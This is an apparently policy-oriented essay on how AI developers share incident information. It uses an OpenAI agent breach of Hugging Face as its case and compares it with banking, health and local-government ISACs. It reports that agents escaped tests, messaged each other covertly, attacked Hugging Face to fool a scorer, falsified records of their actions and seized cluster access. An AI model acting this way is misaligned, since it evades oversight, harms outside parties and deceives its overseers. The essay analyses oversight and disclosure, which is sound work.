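Hugging Face might have benefited from an early warning too. On 26 May, agents used six exposed Hugging Face user tokens, which work like passwords, and created a repository on its site. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in, and hasn't made clear when its staff discovered the May activity. If they knew in May, they could have told Hugging Face in a short email that someone's agents were collecting its users' credentials.

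### How the two companies made the connection

Several of Hugging Face's security systems picked up signs of the attack, but the company failed to connect them and raise the alarm, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's later forensic report. Hugging Face's security team cut the agents off on 13 July.

Three days later, Hugging Face told the public that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents and that the company did not know which model was running them. It had reported the breach to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and gave an email address for anyone who thought they had been affected.

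OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Apparently, neither company realised that the intruder was OpenAI's. When the alert came on 19 July, OpenAI's staff did not connect it with the news from Hugging Face.

OpenAI found the link on 20 July, while going through files that the agents had stored with another company. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

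Hugging Face therefore held evidence pointing to OpenAI, though it isn't clear when its staff found the server's name or realised whose server it was. Once the two security teams shared their evidence, they identified the source of the attack within a day. If they had done so on 16 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests about three days sooner. In the meantime, OpenAI's agents were attacking the company's own network, and on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster on it.

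### How long each party waited

The delays varied a great deal.

| Who needed to know | From | Until | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog | Agents first exploit the flaw that OpenAI later reported, 26 June | OpenAI reports it, 6 July | 10 days |
| Hugging Face | The break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI says its agents may be responsible, 20 July | 9 days |
| The public | The break-in begins, 11 July | OpenAI names itself, 21 July | 10 days |
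| Owners of accounts on other services | Agents begin using one such account, 9 July | OpenAI is still notifying service owners, 28 July | Up to 19 days, possibly more |
| Other AI developers | Agents reach the internet and an OpenAI team notices, late May | OpenAI describes the message board in public, 5 August | About 10 weeks |

The figure for other developers assumes that nobody at OpenAI told them privately. Press accounts reported that Hugging Face waited ten days to be told. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying a Wall Street Journal story, counted from the attack to OpenAI's confirmation that week. OpenAI's technical report dates the first notice to 20 July, a day before the public announcement.

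OpenAI spent most of the nine days unaware that its agents were involved. It told Hugging Face on the same day that it made the connection, about as fast as anyone could ask. Its main failure was taking so long to notice that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged OpenAI's monitoring inadequate based on the company's own report. OpenAI has since said that the monitoring it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

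JFrog did best. OpenAI reported the first flaw to the company a day after OpenAI's security team found the damage, and reported others as its investigation found them. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog had released a fix to all its customers by 27 July, including companies that run the software on their own machines. Software companies have had decades to work out how to report flaws to each other. OpenAI has a written policy for reporting flaws in other companies' products, which in some circumstances lets it go to bodies such as CISA without the vendor's consent.

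In its running notice on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used accounts on four other services. They relayed traffic through one, stored data in another, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. The technical report names the cloud company Modal, where agents took over a customer's application, but calls another service only "Organization 1". OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond the misuse of one user's account, so its other customers may have had little to do.

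### Why the details took until August

OpenAI's short first notice described the two models and explained roughly how they had escaped. OpenAI called the findings preliminary and said it was publishing them to help defenders.

A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) on 24 July that OpenAI was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a technical report afterwards. The day before, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing.

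Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" on 25 July. He had asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. A few days later Hugging Face published a detailed account, which ran to 23 pages when a reporter for Fortune (2026) printed it out. OpenAI's update at the same time consisted of seven bullet points.

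OpenAI had decent reasons to wait. It did not name JFrog's software until 28 July, after JFrog had released the fix, and naming it earlier might have helped other attackers. The investigation was also very large, and a hasty account could easily have been wrong. In its first notice, OpenAI said the models had been looking for test answers, but the outside investigators later concluded that this was not the main motive.

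These reasons don't explain everything OpenAI held back. On 20 July its staff shut down 311 parts of the server that agents had been using to leave each other messages, so OpenAI knew by then that agents it had meant to keep apart were communicating. OpenAI didn't mention this in its notice of 21 July or its update a week later, and the public first heard about it at Black Hat on 5 August. During those 16 days, another developer could have checked its own shared servers for such messages without knowing about JFrog's flaws.

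The August report still left gaps. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report contained no code and was less technical than Hugging Face's.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI also asked two outside research groups to look at the agents' behaviour. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their developers. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood did the work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation and its findings.

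The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to look at more data. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They spoke to nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI had also cut off its own researchers' access to it.

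OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the question about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs, as well as the message boards that agents had used in training since May.

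The researchers were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It let them publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report had contained over a hundred. They stated at the start of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

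They also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They still stood by their conclusions.

The published findings were still awkward for OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the test answers. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. Agents had also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained small falsifications. That finding would be useful to any developer that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

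A company's right to remove material from an outside report doesn't necessarily make the report worthless. OpenAI's control over the scope probably mattered more. The most damaging facts about its management were that a team saw warning signs in May and that on-call staff let a test continue in June. The outsiders had no mandate to look into either, so the public learned of both from OpenAI.

METR depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence, though not for money, and it will need that access again. A sharing body that relies on its members for information is in much the same position, however it collects its dues. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. In this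 case OpenAI let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played the smaller part in the attack, but not the main model. The agreed scope did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

### What came out later

The breach was one of many incidents involving AI agents. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented 44 in which major developers' agents escaped from tests, made up results or did things their users did not want. In September OpenAI added its own six cases, mentioned earlier. Transluce, an outside group, also published findings, and on 26 September Axios reported that tens of thousands of episodes were under review.

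That last number gives some support to the Forum's worry about volume. Nobody at Anthropic or Google could read tens of thousands of raw reports from a competitor, and most of the episodes may have been trivial. Someone has to sort the reports first. Each developer currently sorts its own, so the company with the most to lose decides which episodes its rivals hear about.

Agents had also used a German-language wiki, and OpenAI had reportedly known about this for months before disclosing it. If so, that delay differed from the nine days in July, when OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents had attacked anyone. Better monitoring would have shortened the July delay, but it wouldn't make a company disclose what it already knows.

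### The Forum's absence from the record

No public document seems to describe a role for the Frontier Model Forum in the response. OpenAI did not mention the Forum in its July notice, technical report or August blog post. The Forum's list of publications contains no finding about OpenAI.

OpenAI's silence about the industry's own safety body is mildly informative, because OpenAI credited the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog for their help, and even mentioned its outside lawyers. It also wrote at some length about lessons for the whole AI industry, where a mention of the body would have fitted easily.

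But the Forum's channel is confidential, so OpenAI could have sent the other five members a full account on 22 July without leaving any public trace. A company wouldn't normally list its messages to competitors in a technical report, and the outside investigators would have had little reason to raise the subject because OpenAI's handling of the incident was beyond their remit. The Forum could settle the matter by stating whether and when its members received a report, without revealing its contents.

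The record is much clearer about those outside the Forum. Hugging Face and JFrog heard from OpenAI directly. OpenAI promised to contact the owners of the other services itself, and it informed the public through its website and a conference talk. None of them needed the Forum to learn what they did, and there is no sign that it helped any of them learn it sooner.

### What a members-only channel could have sped up

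The most valuable early warning for the other five members would have been a report in late May or June that agents in training were leaving each other messages on a shared server and using it to reach the internet. This could have given them up to ten weeks' notice. They had reason to care, since Anthropic's agents had also escaped from a test environment, and Wijk and colleagues noted reports of improvised message boards in incidents at other companies. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the importance of what its staff had seen, and decide that an escape belonged in a channel whose published categories don't clearly cover one.

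The channel could more realistically have helped after 20 July. OpenAI could have told members about the message board that day and shared details as it investigated, up to five weeks before the full report. Sharing unfinished findings with a few security teams is less risky than publishing them, because the recipients can ask questions and mistakes don't require a public correction. If the Forum's channel works as its members say, it should have carried these updates in late July.

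The Forum would have been a poor way to spread news of the flaws in JFrog's software, since JFrog could reach all of its customers. A warning through the Forum might have let Microsoft or Google protect themselves before the fix was ready, but other companies running the same software would not have received it.

The members-only channel could have done almost nothing for Hugging Face. A message from Hugging Face to the developers might have shortened the episode. On 16 July Hugging Face had evidence about the attacker but did not know whose model it was. It could have sent the server and account names it had found to every major developer and asked them to check the names against their own systems. The Forum connects six of the developers most likely to have built the model, so a staff member there could have passed on the request in an afternoon. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the attack,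 but its engineers would surely have recognised the name of their own server.

Hugging Face also needed help analysing the attack. Commercial AI models refused to process the logs because they were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware identified the models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI later brought the company into its trusted access programme for cyber defenders, but by then Hugging Face had contained the attack and begun reconstructing it with its own models. An emergency contact at the Forum might have found someone at Anthropic to arrange access within hours. Neither request would have required any member to reveal a secret to its rivals.

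In response to the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to safety and security work. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind. OpenAI presented these steps as its own decisions, and there is no public sign that the Forum or any of the other companies that fund it asked for them.

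## Dues-funded sharing centres in finance and health

Banks have been telling competitors about their own security breaches for much longer than AI developers have. Their Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) opened in October 1999. Like the Forum, it began as a small group that included the biggest companies in its industry. It has since admitted thousands of smaller firms, though these get fewer services and many have no vote.

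### From 61 members to several thousand

In January 2003 FS-ISAC had 61 members, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2003). FS-ISAC estimated that these members held over 90% of the industry's assets, although they were a very small share of its institutions. It could also respond quickly. When the ILOVEYOU virus spread by email in May 2000, FS-ISAC posted an alert several hours before the FBI's infrastructure unit knew of the threat.

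GAO reported that FS-ISAC was planning a "next-generation" service that would send some warnings to every financial institution. FS-ISAC had no obvious way to pay for it, since its 61 members had little reason to fund warnings for everyone else, and it was considering whether industry groups or the federal government might cover the cost. GAO also noted that the Treasury, the government's lead agency for the sector, had never fully assessed whether grants, tax incentives or regulation would bring more firms in.

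The Treasury Department's *Announcement of the Next Generation Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center* (December 2003) describes a one-time purchase of $2 million in services, meant to expand a system for about 80 institutions to all 30,000, or about $67 per institution. In return, the Treasury expected a confidential forum, warnings about physical as well as computer threats, and a notification service that would switch to telephone and fax if the internet failed. It also wanted more than 16 numerical measures of how well the centre was working. Basic membership was free, and the higher levels cost $750, $10,000 and $50,000. The Treasury and FS-ISAC thought fees could cover all costs by the end of the 2005 fiscal year.

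Trade bodies and regulators did much of the recruiting after that. Johnson (2014), testifying to the Senate for the American Bankers Association, called the association a "primary driver" of FS-ISAC's growth from under 100 members to over 4,700. FFIEC's *Cybersecurity Threat and Vulnerability Monitoring and Sharing Statement* (2014), issued on behalf of US banking regulators, recommended that institutions of all sizes take part. Small banks can ignore a trade association more easily than the regulators who inspect them. Nelson (2018), FS-ISAC's president, told senators in *Testimony of Bill Nelson* that it had about 7,000 members and that more than 4,500 community institutions had joined since 2014.

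The reported number of members has since fallen. FS-ISAC's tax return for 2024, which Siviq's *Fs-Isac Inc* reproduces, mentions more than 5,000. Part of the fall may be because FS-ISAC no longer counts some small US banks and credit unions as members. Its *Operating Rules*, in force since 2022, describe a separate class of participant for those that choose to receive only critical notices.

The Forum couldn't easily repeat this growth. No regulator is urging small AI companies to join it, and its membership criteria would keep most of them out.

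### What smaller firms receive

FS-ISAC has tried several ways of reaching firms that pay little or nothing. In 2015 it let the Federal Reserve Banks send a weekly risk summary, written for community institutions, to more than 10,000 of their customers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FS-ISAC to Offer Threat Intel to Federal Reserve Bank Customers* (2015). A weekly summary helps a bank plan its defences, but an attack can be over before the next one arrives.

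Under its 2022 rules, FS-ISAC promises to send one class of participants critical notices about major or crisis-level incidents immediately. The class is open only to banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets. These participants can't use the members' platforms, so they don't see reports of ordinary attacks and can't ask other banks about unusual activity on their own networks.

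Full members get different services depending on their tier, which FS-ISAC bases on a firm's industry and its assets, revenue or funds under management. FS-ISAC lists these benefits for 2025:

| Benefit | Smallest members (tier 6) | Largest members (tier S) |
|---|---|---|
| Logins for the alerts platform | 4 | Unlimited |
| Threat briefings by call, twice a month | No | Yes |
| Automated feeds of technical warning signs | At extra cost | Included |
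| Eligibility for the committee that sets the threat level | No | Yes |
| Monthly meeting of security chiefs | No | Yes |
| Eligibility for the media response team | No | Yes |

Small members can therefore read the alerts, and a bank with one security employee needs few logins. Their main disadvantage is missing private conversations with other members. A security chief who is unsure about an attack will probably mention it to a few peers in a private meeting before writing it up for thousands of firms, so those peers hear about it first and can ask questions.

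FS-ISAC's staff can also phone a company to warn it of an attack, even before it has started paying. On its 25th anniversary page, FS-ISAC quotes a member whose company was on a six-month free trial when Nelson called urgently to warn that attackers were about to flood its systems with traffic. The company's network team was able to start responding. FS-ISAC chose this flattering story for its anniversary, so it doesn't show how often such calls happen.

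Suppliers to the banks can also take part, through a programme for critical providers. Companies such as Akamai and Google Cloud use it to share what they see, and they can talk to the whole sector in real time during an incident. Hugging Face had no such channel to the large AI developers in July.

Other outsiders get much less from FS-ISAC. Its rules admit regulators' staff only if they need the information for a purpose such as protecting their own systems. FS-ISAC gives government agencies a member's information only with that member's explicit permission, and without the member's name. The rules provide no way for a bank's customers or an independent researcher to submit a report. FS-ISAC does well at letting small banks in a crisis and large suppliers receive and submit information in time to act, but it does poorly for nearly all other non-members.

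### Money and votes

No single bank seems able to threaten FS-ISAC by withholding its fee. ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*, which collects FS-ISAC's tax filings, shows revenue rising from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million in 2024. Nearly 98% of the 2024 figure came from "program services", which doesn't separate membership fees from other income such as sponsorship. Even if all of it were fees, the average would be under $10,000 a member. If the Forum's six members pay equally, each provides a sixth of its budget. A bank would have to pay FS-ISAC about $8.5 million a year to provide the same share.

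The filings also suggest that FS-ISAC eventually became self-supporting, as the Treasury had hoped. It recorded no contributions or grants in nine of the thirteen years for which ProPublica gives figures. But it lost money every year from 2018 to 2021, and at the end of 2020 its liabilities exceeded its assets by about $1.2 million. By the end of 2024 it had about $51 million in cash and investments, more than a year's spending, although part of that was income for services it had yet to provide.

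Voting rules give large members more power. Only the top five of FS-ISAC's nine membership tiers elect the board, according to the tax return that Siviq reproduces. A small credit union's security chief can run for the board but can't vote.

FS-ISAC's *Board of Directors* lists sixteen directors from member firms and one from its own staff. Almost all the firms are large, including Bank of America, Citi, JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo, Lloyds, ING and AXA. The chair, Stephen Sparkes, is TD Bank's chief information security officer, whereas most of the Forum's directors work in policy or public affairs. The difference matters because a security chief has some professional reason to want other banks' incidents described accurately, even when a colleague in public affairs would prefer silence.

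Staff can depend on members for future jobs as well as for dues. FS-ISAC (2026) announced in September that John Denning, its chief security officer, would become interim chief executive. Denning had spent more than thirteen years at Bank of America. That experience is useful, and there is nothing improper about it, but staff who came from large banks and may want to return have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

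### Why firms join and then hold back

In April 2001 GAO reported that FS-ISAC was receiving information from the FBI's infrastructure unit but had sent none back, because their reporting systems were incompatible and FS-ISAC was worried about confidentiality. The two bodies had signed an agreement by June 2002. The main difficulty for sharing centres is that members are also tempted to take information from one another without giving any, a problem economists began to model at about this time.

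In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn model what happens when firms share security information. Each firm spends on security until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected losses. When firms share what they learn, each can reach its old level of protection for less money, so each cuts its spending. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the cuts. The firms are all better off if they all share as agreed, but each would do better still by using the others' information and withholding its own, so the agreement fails without some extra incentive.

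Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition for customers to the analysis in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, rival firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Sharing more makes it worthwhile to invest more, and vice versa. Sharing is more valuable to larger firms, and in industries where customers can easily switch between similar products.

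The two models differ on whether sharing makes firms spend less on security, largely because customers react to security only in the second. It isn't clear which better fits banking, since few people know how secure their bank is. If Gal-Or and Ghose are right, frontier developers stand to gain unusually large benefits from sharing, because they are big companies selling similar products. However, a large gain for the group doesn't ensure that any one company will contribute.

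### A worked example

Suppose six banks set up a centre. Reporting its incidents for a year costs a bank $30,000, of which $5,000 is staff time and $25,000 is expected losses from leaks, lawsuits and worried customers. The bank's reports save each of the other five banks $10,000.

If all six banks share, each receives reports worth $50,000 and pays $30,000 to send its own, for a gain of $20,000. If none share, none gain anything, so all six prefer a centre where everyone shares. But a bank that stops sharing saves $30,000 whatever the others do. If the other five continue, it still receives their reports and gains the full $50,000. If every bank stops for this reason, there are no reports to receive and each bank gains nothing.

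Suppose a body has *n* members, and each member loses *c* by sharing its reports, which are worth *b* to each of the others. Members are better off if they all share than if none do whenever (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. But as long as *c* is above zero, each member still prefers to receive reports without sharing its own.

A host can change these sums in several ways.

| Arrangement | Gain from sharing when the other five share | Gain from only listening when the other five share |
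|---|---|---|
| No special rules | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Anonymity cuts the cost of sharing to $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Every member pays a $15,000 fee | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Members that share nothing pay a $35,000 surcharge | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Members that share nothing receive nothing | $20,000 | $0 |

Anonymity helps because most of the cost in this example comes from being identified. It reduces the advantage of staying silent from $30,000 to $10,000, which reflects the time spent writing reports and the remaining risk of a leak. FS-ISAC relies on this method. Its alerts name the member that sent the information only if that member agrees, and anything without a label is AMBER by default. This probably works well with thousands of members, but it would save less in a group as small as the Forum.

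A flat fee doesn't affect whether a member shares incidents, because the member pays it either way. FS-ISAC's fees vary with a member's size but not with how much it contributes, so they pay for the staff without giving members a reason to report. A surcharge on members that don't share does give them a reason, once it exceeds the cost of sharing. Deciding what counts as sharing is awkward, because a member could avoid the surcharge by sending in worthless reports, and the host would then have to tell a paying customer that its reports weren't good enough.

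Reciprocity, under which silent members receive nothing, works in the example but is hard to start. A bank spends $30,000 to share, and the reports it receives are worth more than that only if at least four of the other five banks also share. If it expects fewer, it stays out, and the others might too. Anonymity makes starting much easier because it lowers the cost to $10,000, so a bank gains if just two others share. Strict reciprocity also has a serious drawback, since the host must withhold a warning from a firm it knows is in danger.

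FS-ISAC uses a mild form of reciprocity. Members can nominate themselves for the committee that sets the sector's threat level, and acceptance depends partly on how much they have shared. Members who share less still receive alerts.

The example leaves out banks' exposure to each other's failures, which gives them a good reason to share. If each rescued competitor also saves the sender $7,000 in losses, sharing saves it an extra $35,000, which is more than the $30,000 cost. Frontier developers are less financially exposed to each other, but a bad enough accident at one of them could bring new restrictions on all six.

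There is little hard evidence of how much members share. Nelson told the Senate that discussion and participation in FS-ISAC's largest group, for community institutions, had risen by 24% in 2017, but that figure doesn't measure how many members submitted an incident. In testimony to the House, Silberstein (2022), then FS-ISAC's chief executive, described a wave of traffic-flooding attacks on more than 100 financial institutions and argued that, without sharing, thousands could have been attacked. That may be right, but nobody can verify how many attacks sharing prevented, and FS-ISAC has an obvious interest in a large estimate. The number of members that submitted at least one incident in a year would be more informative. The Treasury's 2003 contract called for measures of roughly this kind.

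### The largest banks' separate centre

Around 2016, the chief executives of eight large US banks set up a more exclusive group, the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center (FSARC). The banks were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, BNY Mellon and State Street. Another eight institutions soon joined, including the main market utilities, which clear and settle payments and trades.

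FSARC dealt with attacks that could bring down the whole financial system. Nelson said it first identified the processes and technologies the sector depended on, then looked for the risks to each and planned how to keep them running. It worked with the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence and defence communities to give early warning of attacks on those systems, and with law enforcement to disrupt the most capable attackers.

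FSARC was legally a subsidiary of FS-ISAC but had its own senior staff. According to ProPublica, FSARC's chief executive earned $950,000 in 2019, while FS-ISAC's chief executive earned about $836,000. Four FSARC executives together earned about $1.9 million in 2020. In late 2020 FSARC became the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which also admits energy companies, and its executives stop appearing in FS-ISAC's filings the following year.

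The case for a small group like this is strong. Nelson mentioned that FS-ISAC's most recent emergency call had over 3,000 participants. A call that size works well for warning banks about a new software flaw, but it is a terrible place to admit that an intruder is inside a system that settles trillions of dollars. Sixteen institutions can get to know each other's security staff, and government agencies will tell sixteen vetted people things they would never tell thousands. The members also have roughly equal amounts to offer, which makes it easier to notice when one isn't contributing.

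In the worked example, suppose the two largest of the six banks swap reports privately. If they trust each other enough to send details worth $40,000 at a cost of $10,000, each gains $30,000, compared with the $20,000 it gained from sharing with all five others. If they then stop reporting to the wider centre, each of the remaining four banks hears from three others instead of five. The reports it receives are now worth $30,000, which just covers the cost of sending its own and leaves no net gain. In practice the loss could be greater, because the largest banks probably see more new attacks than the others.

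How much this objection applies to FSARC depends on whether its members kept sending ordinary reports to FS-ISAC. They stayed involved in FS-ISAC, and four of FSARC's eight founders have directors on its board today. Nelson's account mentions collaboration with industry partners but doesn't explain how FSARC's findings reached the other 7,000 or so members. For some of the work, whether they did hardly matters, since a community bank can do nothing with a study of how trades settle, but it could certainly use a description of malicious software that a large bank had just found on its network.

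The comparison is a little discouraging for AI. When the largest banks formed their own smaller group, the rest of the sector already had a centre with thousands of members and its own analysts. The Forum is a similarly small group with no such centre around it, so there is no default channel for passing on what its six members keep among themselves.

### Health-ISAC and the Change Healthcare attack

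The health sector's centre, Health-ISAC, also charges by size but gives every member the same benefits. Its listed rates run from $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue below $100 million to $95,000 for those with $100 billion or more, with special rates for non-profits and medical schools. Small members fare better than under FS-ISAC's tiers, but still pay more relative to their revenue. A group of clinics with revenue of $50 million pays $48 per million dollars of revenue, while a company with revenue of $100 billion pays 95 cents. Health-ISAC's directors are unpaid volunteers who lead security at health organisations (Health-ISAC, 2025).

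In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that handles insurance claims and payments for much of the American health system. For weeks, hospitals and pharmacies had trouble getting paid. They urgently needed to know whether their connections to the company were safe, and other health companies needed to know how the attackers had got in.

UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, explained how the criminals got in when Congress questioned him on 1 May, about ten weeks after the company discovered the attack. They had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, the second check that many people need to read their email. It was an embarrassing admission for a company of that size.

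This is only a mild criticism of Health-ISAC, which may have helped hospitals a great deal during those ten weeks. A sharing centre has no right to search a company's network or summon its chief executive. If UnitedHealth was a member, Health-ISAC could easily have managed without the company's fee, since today's top rate is only $95,000. A member connected to so many hospitals would have been harder to replace, and Health-ISAC would still have needed UnitedHealth's permission to see the evidence.

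### Public findings and penalties

There is no well-known case of an ISAC publicly faulting a large member. ISACs have handled companies' incidents since about 2000, so this is fairly strong evidence that they don't do it.

FS-ISAC's rules would make it difficult to warn members against a supplier that keeps causing break-ins. Staff would usually be working from material that they can't attribute to a member without its consent, and FS-ISAC won't even disclose that a firm is a member without permission. To comply with antitrust law, the rules also forbid staff and directors from recommending in its forums that members jointly boycott or adopt any company's products. FS-ISAC can therefore describe each break-in, but it must leave every bank to decide for itself whether to keep buying from the supplier.

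During a crisis, FS-ISAC's media response team works to keep the sector's public message consistent and "preserve confidence in the global financial system". Only communications executives from firms in the top two membership tiers can join.

An ISAC's silence about its members' mistakes is more defensible for banks than it would be for AI developers. A statement that a named bank had been careless with its security could start a run on it even if it was otherwise sound. Banks also have regulators who inspect their security and can punish them, as Nelson reminded the Senate, so a careless bank can still be held to account when the ISAC stays silent. The Forum's members can't suffer a bank run and have no comparable inspectors, so if the Forum stays silent about a member's mistakes, there may be nobody else who can find them.

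FS-ISAC has one serious penalty, which is for breaching the antitrust rules on matters such as price fixing and boycotts. After a board review, the member may lose its membership and the rest of its annual fee. A member that doesn't share an incident breaks no rule, because FS-ISAC makes sharing voluntary for every tier.

There is no public sign that FS-ISAC has ever expelled or suspended a large bank. If a bank contested a penalty, the case would go to arbitration, and neither side could normally reveal that the arbitration had happened without the other's consent. The most that can be said is that FS-ISAC may have penalised a dominant funder.

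## The state and local government centre that began charging fees in 2025

FS-ISAC began with a few dozen paying members and gradually found ways to reach firms that paid little or nothing. By contrast, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves American state and local governments, was free to join for about two decades, until it lost its federal funding in 2025 and began to charge. Eight months after the last of the federal money ran out, about 70% of its members had left.

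New York state launched the centre in 2003 and paid for it at first, as Inside Cybersecurity reported. About ten states were soon taking part, and a federal agreement followed in 2004. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit in upstate New York, now runs the centre. Other ISACs charge dues, but the Washington Examiner's *Washington limits states’ access to critical cyber resources* explains that governments can't raise their rates to cover security costs. They can raise taxes, but rarely quickly enough to respond to new threats. Federal money therefore kept this centre free.

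### What members got for free

The centre passed on warnings and also helped governments block and respond to attacks. If a county employee clicked a link in a forged email, the centre's domain-blocking service might stop the computer from reaching the attacker's website. If it didn't, the county could call the centre's security staff for help at any hour. A big city could buy most of these services from a security company, but a village with one part-time technician probably couldn't.

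Government Technology reported that 78% of counties responding to a National Association of Counties survey used the centre in some way, though counties that answer cybersecurity surveys may well use such services more than most. The centre had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories, on the day its federal funding ended, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### How the federal money ended

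On 6 March 2025 the federal government cancelled its funding for ten categories of the centre's work, including threat analysis, incident response and training, according to the *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). The National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026) puts the cut at $10 million, about half of the centre's budget. The government kept paying for domain blocking, security advisories and some network sensors until CISA's agreement with CIS expired on 30 September. In the meantime, CIS spent over $1 million a month of its own money to keep the other services running.

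CISA argued that some of the services overlapped with help it already gave, as ITIF's *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill* (2026) notes. In place of the agreement, CISA pointed state and local governments to federal grants, free tools and its own experts. But the Department of Homeland Security had barred those governments from spending its main cybersecurity grant on the centre. In June 2026 FEMA, the department's emergency agency, said they could buy individual services with the grant but not a membership that bundled several together, according to StateScoop's *State, local cyber grant funding can’t be used on ‘bundled’ services*. CIS has since announced that the grants can also help pay for membership.

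For most of the first year, then, towns had to pay the fee from other funds, and many governments had already set their budgets when the fees began. The fall in membership therefore reflects the short notice and the grant rules as well as the price.

### The fees for a town and a state

The Center for Internet Security's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services* gives the lowest and highest rates for a single organisation and two of the rates for a whole state. (SLTT stands for state, local, tribal and territorial.)

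| Buyer | Annual fee |
|---|---|
| One organisation with a budget under $25 million | Up to $1,495 |
| One organisation with a budget over $1 billion | $29,995 |
| A state with fewer than 1 million people, covering all its public bodies | $175,000 |
| A state with 15–25 million people, covering all its public bodies | $850,000 |

A town with an annual budget of $3 million would pay $1,495, or about $500 for every million it spends. A city with a budget of $3 billion would pay about $10 per million. Like the health centre's dues, the fees rise with size but much more slowly than budgets do. If the town can't afford the fee, it can ask for a free first year, but after that it would have to pay or find another subsidy.

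A state with 700,000 people and 400 eligible public bodies could cover all of them for $175,000, or about $440 each. If they all joined separately at the small-town rate, they would pay $598,000 in total. The state's purchase is cheaper than separate memberships once 118 of them enrol. If only 80 do, the state pays about $2,190 for each, and buying 80 single memberships would have cost less.

Enrolment could be low even where a state pays, because the payment doesn't enrol anyone automatically. In California, for example, each locality still has to register and choose the statewide option, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

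### Who paid and who left

By June 2026 the centre had 5,618 members, which Cybersecurity Dive broke down as follows.

| Members in June 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| States and territories | 23 |
| Local bodies with their own membership | About 2,700 |
| Local bodies covered by a state's purchase | 2,895 |

Fifteen states had bought membership for all their localities. CIS says these purchases cover close to 28,000 organisations, well above its old peak of about 19,000, but the 28,000 includes every eligible organisation, and only about a tenth of them had enrolled by June. The rest could have joined for free, so price did not keep them out. Some had probably not heard of the offer, and others may have had nobody with time to read the alerts.

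The old membership figure also overstates how many governments used the free service. Free members accumulate easily over twenty years, and some of the 18,574 must have been members in name only. In June CIS was only beginning to remove the thousands of localities that had neither paid nor cancelled, starting with those that used its services little. The number of governments that lost something they relied on is certainly smaller than 13,000, though nobody seems to have counted them.

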